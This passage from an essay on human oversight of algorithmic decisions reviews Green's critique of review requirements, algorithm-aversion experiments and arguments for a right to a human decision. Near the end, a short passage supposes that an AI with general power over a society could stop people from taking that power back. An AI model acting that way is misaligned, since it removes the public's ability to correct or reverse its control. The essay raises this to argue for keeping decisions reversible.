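Ben Green's study is the best-known criticism of such laws. He collected 41 laws, bills, guidelines, manuals and court rulings on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Fourteen let an algorithm advise officials as long as the officials can reject its advice. The other seven require "meaningful" human involvement. None defines the word precisely, but they suggest that a reviewer should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and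 consider all the relevant information.

Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people. Restrictions on solely automated decisions have no effect where an official already signs off every case, as usually happens in criminal justice and child welfare. Freedom to reject an algorithm's advice helps only if officials can tell when the advice is wrong. London police checking matches from a live facial recognition system thought the matches were correct three times as often as they were. When American judges override risk scores, they often do so to detain people whom the algorithm would release.

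Requiring reviewers to understand the algorithm may not help much either. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust an algorithm's recommendations more, even incorrect ones, and others in which people who could see how a model worked were worse at noticing its errors. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Green also points out that an agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to check its predictions.

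Green's evidence is a good reason not to assume that review works, but his claim that people can't reliably do any of these jobs is too strong. He acknowledges that child welfare workers in Allegheny County overrode many faulty scores. Since he wrote, Angelova and colleagues have found about a tenth of the judges in one American city improved on their algorithm. Some reviewers are clearly useful, but a law that requires a reviewer does nothing to ensure that an agency gets a useful one.

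Green also argues that human oversight protects the people who buy and sell bad algorithms from blame. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after facial recognition software wrongly matched his face. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green agrees that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but he holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they put an unreliable system into use. Like the safety operator in Tempe, the officers were closest to the failure and had little say over the technology.

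Agencies can also use the human reviewer to defend an algorithm from criticism. Austria's public employment service praised the precision and objectivity of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get. When people objected, the service described the algorithm as merely a "second opinion" that staff had to review.

Courts have relied on the same reassurance. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS at sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and it then exposes defendants to its errors. Even if the score were one consideration among many, it would change the sentence in some borderline cases, and those defendants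 would have the same complaint as Loomis.

### What the human is there to do

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, blame part of the problem on lawmakers who never say what they want the human for. They distinguish nine roles, which would look something like this in a benefits office:

| Role | What the caseworker would do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Notice that a redundancy payment is not a salary |
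| Resilience | Keep claims moving when the software fails |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the refusal |
| Dignitary | Treat the tenant as a person rather than a file |
| Accountability | Answer for the decision |
| Stand-in | Represent human values in the process |
| Friction | Slow the process down |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job that the software would otherwise take |
| Interface | Help the tenant deal with the system |

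One caseworker can't necessarily do all of these. A caseworker who answers the phone kindly may have no power to change the decision, and one whose job is to slow things down will annoy a manager who bought the software to save time. A law that makes a caseworker accountable without letting her correct anything creates another moral crumple zone.

The roles also affect which evidence is relevant. Experiments in which reviewers made an accurate algorithm's results worse are strong evidence against relying on reviewers for corrections, but they don't show whether the tenant got an explanation or felt listened to. Article 14 mainly serves correction and resilience, since it aims to reduce risks and lets overseers stop the system. A right to give one's side to a person, as under Article 22, also serves dignity.

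Crootof and her co-authors say lawmakers fall into the "MABA-MABA trap" when they assume that a person plus a machine will have the strengths of both. The name comes from old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The pair can just as easily have the weaknesses of both, as when radiologists double-counted evidence that the AI had already used. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economics institute ZEW, similarly complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

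Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to regulate the whole system, including the software's design, the person's working conditions and the organisation around them, and they look to railways and nuclear reactors for lessons. They take no position on whether people or algorithms should decide, partly because they disagree with each other. A footnote indicates that Price is more optimistic about the technology than Crootof.

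### Making review real

Defenders of oversight can reply that these criticisms apply only to bad review. A caseworker who has to clear 120 refusals in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each and is likely to miss errors. She might do much better if she had more time, the tenant's bank statements and the authority to reverse a refusal without asking a manager. Article 26 of the AI Act moves in this direction by requiring that reviewers have competence, training, authority and support, though it sets no minimum time per case.

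It is harder to check whether overseers are doing the job. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists, among the requirements, understanding a system's limits and staying aware of one's own tendency to trust it too much. An office can easily prove that its staff took a course on both, but flawed advice still misled many of the physicians in Lahore after they had taken a course.

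According to Green, European and British regulators have warned in guidance that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often. Checking how often they agree would catch some rubber-stamping, but it is a poor test of reviewers when the algorithm is accurate. If 98% of the algorithm's refusals are right, a perfect reviewer would overturn only 2%. If a reviewer overturned 10% to look independent, at least four in five of those reversals would be wrong.

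A better test would use cases with known answers. The office could slip some wrong refusals into a caseworker's normal queue, along with correct ones, and record how many of each she overturned. Suppose the algorithm refuses 2,000 tenants a year, 200 of them wrongly, and caseworkers in the test reverse half of the wrong refusals and 5% of the correct ones. Reviewing every refusal would then get payments to about 100 tenants who were wrongly refused and about 90 who don't qualify. With these estimates, people could decide whether to accept that tradeoff. Many would, because losing a home is worse than an undeserved payment.

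There is little evidence yet that testing overseers in this way improves real decisions. The most encouraging recent result comes from the fact-checking experiment, which measured the performance of people and GPT-4o and found that accuracy rose when people handled only the uncertain cases. That experiment tested a way of dividing the work, and its participants were members of the public with no caseload or manager. A government could run an equivalent trial by randomly assigning some offices to test their reviewers and others to carry on as usual, then having independent experts decide a sample of cases from each office.

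### Appeal, audit and approval in advance

Reviewing every refusal is expensive, and in the example it still leaves 100 tenants without money they are owed. Letting tenants appeal to a person takes far less staff time because staff review only the cases of tenants who object. The tenant can also supply information that a routine reviewer may lack, such as the fact that her redundancy payment won't arrive again next month.

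Green objects that appeals put the burden on people already harmed by the decision, many of whom don't know their rights or can't wait for a ruling. If 60 of the 200 wrongly refused tenants appealed and 50 won, 150 would still have nothing. The office could reduce that number by stating the assumed monthly income in its letter, so that tenants could spot the error themselves. It could also pay them provisionally until someone had looked at their cases. Green also objects that the person hearing the appeal may be no better at judging the algorithm than any other reviewer, but this objection is weaker when the tenant brings new facts.

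An audit, by contrast, looks for patterns of error. If experts decided a random 200 of the 2,000 refusals afresh, they could expect to find about 20 mistakes. If half of those involved redundancy payments, correcting the rule on those payments would prevent about 100 wrong refusals a year, as many as the caseworkers would catch by reading every file. The audit wouldn't help this year's tenants unless the office also reopened the refusals that involved redundancy payments. It would also miss rare errors, and it depends on the office being willing to publish embarrassing results.

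All these safeguards start after an agency has chosen its algorithm. Green proposes *institutional oversight*, which would start earlier. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to publish a written justification showing that society shouldn't ban the use outright, that the algorithm is accurate and fair enough for the task, and that the decision doesn't depend too much on individual discretion. If the agency planned to have people review the output, it would also have to show by experiment that they could do so, testing members of the public first and then the officials. After the launch, it would have to keep monitoring how staff used the algorithm.

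The public, or a body that answers to it, would then approve or reject the plan. Green bases this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval, after a public meeting, before they use surveillance technology.

Despite his criticism of algorithms, Green would let an algorithm decide mostly or entirely alone where the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy. He warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse. Working out the tenant's income from her bank records might qualify, but deciding whether to accept a late application because she had been in hospital probably wouldn't. Bail is harder to place because it mixes a prediction with a choice about acceptable risk.

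Approval in advance would have been useful in Utah, where members of the medical licensing board learned from the news that an AI was renewing prescriptions. Before the first patient signed up, they could have asked whether the system could see lab results. But a council may have no one able to judge the agency's experiments, and voting to approve an algorithm doesn't show that it works.

The proposal also requires proof for the algorithm that nobody required for the caseworkers. If caseworkers wrongly refuse 300 tenants a year and the algorithm would wrongly refuse 200, then 100 more tenants are wrongly refused for every year that approval takes. An agency's justification should therefore include the error rate of its existing staff, measured on the same cases. A deadline for the approval decision would also help, as long as missing it didn't lead to automatic approval, which is what would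 happen under the Cicero Institute's bill for medical AI.

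## Is the preference for human judgement discomfort or a reason?

In 2018 Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at identifying defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, officials went back to identifying the pipes themselves and were right far less often. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) mentions Flint as one of several signs that people want humans to make important decisions. Woods attributes such preferences to a bias against machines that make decisions, which he calls *robophobia*.

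### The charge

Woods argues that people and laws regularly choose human decision-makers over machines that perform better, and that people lose health, liberty and lives as a result. Patients prefer a human's diagnosis even when researchers tell them that the computer is more effective. Software is better than lawyers at finding relevant documents in a large collection, but only 31.1% of lawyers in one survey used it in all or most of their cases. Amazon went back to human recruiters after the press reported that its hiring algorithm favoured men, although Woods found no evidence in the coverage that the algorithm was worse than the recruiters. His examples also include judges who blamed a driverless taxi more than a human driver for the same collision.

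The bias can make decisions less fair as well as less accurate. Woods cites a study in which an algorithm found disease that doctors had missed on the X-rays of underserved patients. He also argues that a preference for humans is rarely just a private matter. A man who insists on a human doctor for himself bears most of the risk. But if he chooses the same doctor for his child, drives when a machine would drive more safely, and ignores the lending software at the bank where he works, he puts other people at risk.

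Some of this evidence doesn't show that the machine was better. Woods quotes Tesla's figure of one accident per 3.34 million miles with its driving software on, compared with one crash per 492,000 miles for American cars in general. Those Teslas were only partly automated and had a driver at the wheel, so the figure supports keeping a human on the loop at least as much as it supports relying on a machine alone.

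### What people do with an algorithm's advice

The best-known experiments are in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies with nearly 2,400 people. In the first, 361 participants played a business school's admissions officer and predicted how real students had ranked among their classmates. Before the paid rounds, some saw how 15 of a statistical model's forecasts had turned out, some made 15 forecasts of their own, some did both, and some did neither. Participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count in the ten paid rounds, which earned them $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual rank.

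People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it do better than a human. They also lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

Other researchers often cite this result as proof that people generally distrust algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that participants who had seen no forecasts chose the model more often than the human. Their own experiments found that people often prefer an algorithm's advice. In one, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" and could then revise their guess. Some participants heard that the figure came from an algorithm and others that it was the average of other people's guesses. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm simply averaged the guesses. The researchers measured how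 far each participant moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess toward the advice when it came from an algorithm, and 30% when it came from other people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was advised 163 would therefore move to 152 on an algorithm's advice but only to 149 on other people's. People also relied more on the algorithm when predicting hit songs and romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues asked other researchers to predict the outcome of the attraction experiment, and they expected people to rely more on advice from other people.

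The preference for the algorithm weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own. National security professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. Judges and physicians also usually choose between an algorithm's judgement and their own, so their resistance may have more to do with overconfidence than with fear of machines.

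People seem especially reluctant to use algorithms when outcomes are hard to predict. *A Cloudy Future*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes nine studies in which Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti found that people care a lot about the difference between a perfect forecast and a slightly wrong one, but much less about that between a bad forecast and a worse one. Suppose a model is always off by 10 points, while a human forecaster is exactly right half the time and off by 30 points the other half. The human's average error is larger, at 15 points, but someone hoping for a perfect answer would choose the human. Dietvorst and Bharti conclude that better technology won't remove this reluctance, because even the best possible algorithm can't make an uncertain outcome predictable.

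People also overestimate how well they understand human experts. *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable* (Young, 2022) describes experiments by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues. Participants read about a person or an algorithm judging a defendant's risk of reoffending, a brain or body scan, or a job interview, and thought they understood the person's method better. When the researchers first asked them to explain how the decision would be made, their confidence fell for both, but more for the person, and in some cases the difference disappeared. People seem to assume that a judge or radiologist thinks as they do.

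Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people are more willing to use an algorithm when they can adjust its output. *Putting a Human in the Loop*, on Oxford Law Blogs, summarises a later experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova that also measured accuracy. They asked 292 students to predict other people's scores in a maths test, and told them that a statistical model and human advisers were equally accurate. Students chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept the advice unchanged, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate, and the students were less likely to correct large errors than small ones.

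A hospital could therefore use human review to persuade physicians to accept an algorithm, though this would make decisions somewhat less accurate. That would be worthwhile if physicians would otherwise refuse to use the algorithm, but this reason for review depends on their reluctance and would weaken as they got used to it.

### From a cause to a justification

A psychological explanation for a preference doesn't show that the preference is unjustified. A defendant may distrust a risk score because it feels cold, but if the score is also based on somebody else's criminal record, that error would justify her distrust.

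Some of the experiments undermine particular reasons for preferring human judgement. People who want a human judge because they understand how judges think should be less confident in that reason given Bonezzi's results. And people who watch a model outperform a human and still reject it, with their own money at stake, are probably just making a mistake.

Gambling on a perfect answer is harder to classify, because it can lead to a sensible choice or a dangerous one. In the example above, the person is the better choice if only an exact answer is useful, but the model is better if harm grows in proportion to the error. For a drug dose, where a small error does nothing but a large one could kill, the model is better by a wide margin.

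Most of these experiments also used tasks in which only accuracy mattered, such as guessing a weight, so they can't show whether someone who wants a human judge has a reason unrelated to accuracy. One way to look for such reasons is to suppose that the algorithm is more accurate and ask what objections remain.

### Being heard and given reasons

Huq retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when "one conscientious human being" looked into it. The objection to relying on an algorithm alone still holds when it is more accurate than officials, because an algorithm that is right 99% of the time can be wrong about Taylor, and she may be the person who can prove it.

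Huq sympathises but doesn't think her case justifies a right to a human decision. People who hear appeals also grant some that should fail, and those who appeal may be the richest or best informed rather than the most wronged. He cites federal sentencing in the United States. After the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply, nearly doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Huq adds that when a rule depends on a fixed list of facts, nothing else an applicant says can matter. He would rather improve the data for everyone.

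These replies don't fully answer Taylor. A fixed list of facts doesn't help her if the facts about her are wrong, and improving the data next year won't get her housing now. Correcting a record gives an official much less discretion than sentencing a defendant does. So she has a strong claim to a quick way to challenge the decision.

It is less clear that a person must hear the challenge. Huq was writing about systems that classify people from fixed inputs, whereas a language model can read a letter from Taylor and compare it with her file. The main danger is that a model reviewing its own decision may repeat the mistake, so Taylor would need a different reviewer, either a person or an independent system.

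People may still consider a machine's hearing unfair. Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia tested this in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022). Laypeople rated proceedings before a human judge as fairer than those before an AI, but the difference shrank when the AI held a hearing and gave a decision they could understand. The difference also depended more on how accurate and thorough they expected the judge to be than on distinctively human qualities. If that is right, good evidence of an AI's accuracy should make its hearings seem fairer.

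In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, the law professor Cary Coglianese points out that customers who use eBay's automated system for settling disputes are more likely to return to the site than customers who never had a dispute. That is encouraging for small claims, but losing a refund is very different from losing your home or your liberty.

A human signature on a decision doesn't guarantee that anyone has considered the claimant's argument. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada to have AI read the transcripts and evidence from unemployment benefit hearings and draft the rulings. A human referee would sign or revise each ruling, and officials expected the time per ruling to fall from three hours to five minutes. If a referee disagreed with the AI, the department would investigate. That could expose flaws in the AI but might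 also discourage a busy referee from disagreeing.

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, similarly criticizes research on oversight for focusing on the professional using the system and neglecting whether the person being judged can still understand and question the result.

### Respect for the person

Another objection is that a machine treats people as data. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi argue that databases record what people did but often not why, and that emotion can help a decision-maker recognise what matters in someone's life. They were responding to what they call the "Awful Human Argument", that machines should decide because people decide so badly.

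Huq doubts that human decisions are more respectful in practice. A welfare applicant may have to discuss her failings with a powerful stranger who dislikes her, and she might find a machine less humiliating. Some users of Woebot, an automated therapist, said it was easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. The defendants whose bail hearings took less than five minutes got little human attention.

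People evidently differ about which treatment feels respectful, so respect is a better argument for offering a choice than for requiring a human decision-maker for everyone. In 2022 the White House proposed that people should be able to opt out of automated systems in favour of a human "where appropriate". Woods would allow this for a patient who accepts the extra risk, but asks why everyone should pay for slower and less fair trials because one litigant prefers a human. His objection is reasonable for a dispute over a refund, but weaker when the state is trying to imprison someone, since the defendant didn't choose to be there and the state already pays for protections such as defence lawyers.

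A related demand is that courts judge people as individuals. Huq explains part of it with the example of a laptop whose screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out of the room, can reasonably guess that the screen is blue, but would make the same guess if it weren't. A friend who looks at the screen has a belief that depends on its actual colour.

A court that convicted everyone whose profile made guilt 90% likely might be right more often than some juries. But its verdicts wouldn't depend on what each defendant had done, so people with that profile would have less reason to obey the law. This objection to convicting people on their profiles holds even if an algorithm is more accurate than a jury. It doesn't rule out algorithms that use other evidence, such as fingerprints or witness statements about the particular crime. Huq also thinks the objection matters much less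 for predictions, such as whether a defendant will return to court, than for deciding guilt.

### Authority over contested values

Solove and Matsumi point out that a guilty verdict can be correct, but a prison sentence can't be correct in the same way. Its proper length depends partly on whether punishment is meant to deter, protect the public or give offenders what they deserve. An algorithm can estimate the chance of reoffending but can't settle how much that chance should count. The sentence may also change that chance, because education in prison can reduce reoffending and contact with other inmates can increase it.

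Where values are in dispute, there may be no agreed answer for either the algorithm or the human to match, so this isn't quite a case in which the algorithm is more accurate and a human should decide anyway. Huq otherwise rejects a right to a human decision, but he accepts this point and would not let machines make decisions with ethical components, at least "until it is possible to settle morals by machine". Woods also concedes that an algorithm is the wrong choice if people don't want to state the goal they are pursuing.

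Language models can now discuss the purposes of punishment fluently, so the claim that machines can't handle moral questions at all is less convincing than it was in 2020. But making a good moral argument doesn't give a model, or the company that trained it, the authority to decide how a country punishes people. Legislators have that authority, and voters can remove the ones who use it badly.

As with bail, legislators could set the weights in advance, which would keep people in control of the system without having a person decide every case. That works badly for cases nobody foresaw, like the prisoner's late appeal. Huq adds that vague laws can be useful because they let officials adapt the law over time and stop legislators from controlling every outcome.

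For such cases, and for serious punishment, there is a good argument that a person should decide every time. For punishment, a second argument for this is that a judge should be someone who could be in the defendant's place. Neither argument applies to calculating a tenant's income or renewing a blood-pressure prescription.

### One model's mistakes in every case

Solove and Matsumi warn that an algorithm can repeat one bias across an enormous number of decisions. People are biased too, but they are less consistent, so someone whom one official treats unfairly may do better with another.

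Suppose 10,000 qualified people each apply to the same five employers. If the recruiters decide independently and each wrongly rejects 20% of applicants, there will be 10,000 wrongful rejections, but only about three people will be rejected by all five. Now suppose all five employers use one algorithm, which wrongly rejects 10% and always rejects the same people. Wrongful rejections halve to 5,000, but 1,000 people can't get a job with any of the employers.

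The more accurate system is worse for those 1,000 people. Measuring accuracy one decision at a time would miss this, so the objection holds even when the algorithm outperforms every recruiter. The example exaggerates the difference, because real recruiters share prejudices and their mistakes aren't independent. Shared mistakes can also be easier to correct. Huq argues that developers can reduce a bias by improving one system, which is much easier than retraining thousands of officials.

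Employers or public bodies could avoid some of the danger by using different algorithms and checking whether they reject the same people. But the AI markers agreed with one another more than with lecturers, which shows that different models may have learned the same mistakes. It would therefore help to have people decide some cases independently, though they would not need to decide every case.

### Taking a decision back

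If a court replaces its small-claims section with software, it may find the change hard to undo when problems appear years later, because judges will have moved on and other procedures may have come to depend on the software. *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019) discusses this danger. It describes an Estonian project to have AI decide contract disputes worth up to €7,000 from uploaded documents, with an appeal to a human judge. Keeping the appeal would also keep judges who know how to decide such disputes.

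Flint shows that an institution can quickly take a decision back from an algorithm if people can still make it, though the result in Flint was worse. The risk of losing that ability is greater when only a few experts can do the work and they stop practising. If a hospital's physicians lost their skill, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggests they might, the hospital couldn't easily tell whether its AI was failing. It could reduce that risk by having them practise without the AI. Aviation offers some support for this compromise. Woods admits that automation has made some pilots complacent and contributed to accidents, but says that flying is safer than ever.

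Reversibility matters even more in decisions about who governs. Axios' *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) reported in November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued publicly for keeping humans in charge. In addition to the denial that Castro reported in Newsweek, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said AI should remain subject to democratic processes.

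An AI with general power over a society might be able to prevent people from taking that power back, and its accuracy would help little if its aims turned out to be wrong. A hospital that lets an algorithm discharge low-risk patients can switch it off the next day, but many such decisions could together be hard to reverse. Woods accepts that people might reasonably refuse a useful algorithm if relying on it would give a powerful company too much control. Huq doubts that individual rights to a human decision would do much to prevent this. Competition law and public ownership of important systems would address the problem more directly.

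### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof usually falls on whoever wants to replace a person. *The right to human decision* reports that the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States, among others, have endorsed some form of human review with final authority over important automated decisions. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that lawmakers are more eager to require a human as the stakes rise, despite significant evidence that automation works in high-stakes fields such as health care and transport. Higher stakes justify requiring better evidence before a change. But if that evidence shows that the machine makes fewer mistakes, higher stakes also increase the harm done by keeping the human.

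Woods proposes making machines, rather than people, the default surgeons, judges and taxi drivers. Anyone who wanted a human would have to show that the human was more effective, fairer or safer. Defaults have a powerful effect. Many more people donate organs, for example, if they have to opt out than if they have to opt in. He would even accept some machines that are worse than people now, if there were good reason to expect them to overtake people soon.

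A general presumption in favour of machines has no sound basis, because an algorithm that reads mammograms well may be poor at diagnosing chest pain. Accepting a machine that does worse than physicians also harms today's patients for the benefit of later ones. That harm is often unnecessary, because a hospital can test an algorithm on real cases without acting on its answers. Solove and Matsumi have good reason to demand more scepticism before institutions hand over decisions about people to algorithms.

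But the algorithm's supporters shouldn't bear the burden of proof forever. Suppose a fair trial found that physicians missed ten heart attacks per 1,000 chest-pain patients and an algorithm working alone missed six. If the hospital still wanted physicians to decide, it should have to go beyond the doorman argument and say what they contribute that is worth missing four more heart attacks. It should also have to explain why physicians couldn't contribute the same thing by talking to patients or hearing their objections, without making the diagnosis.

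The amount of proof should also depend on how easily the institution could reverse the change and who would be harmed by mistakes. A school that wants AI to mark weekly quizzes needs little more than a trial and a way for pupils to complain. A state that wants AI to decide who goes to jail needs much stronger evidence and public agreement about what the AI should aim for.

Huq suggests replacing the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", one that uses sound data and respects privacy, equality and due process. Coglianese expects that people may eventually demand a right to a machine's decision where it is better than a human's. A patient could already make a strong case for that right if their physician missed a heart attack that the hospital's own algorithm would have caught.
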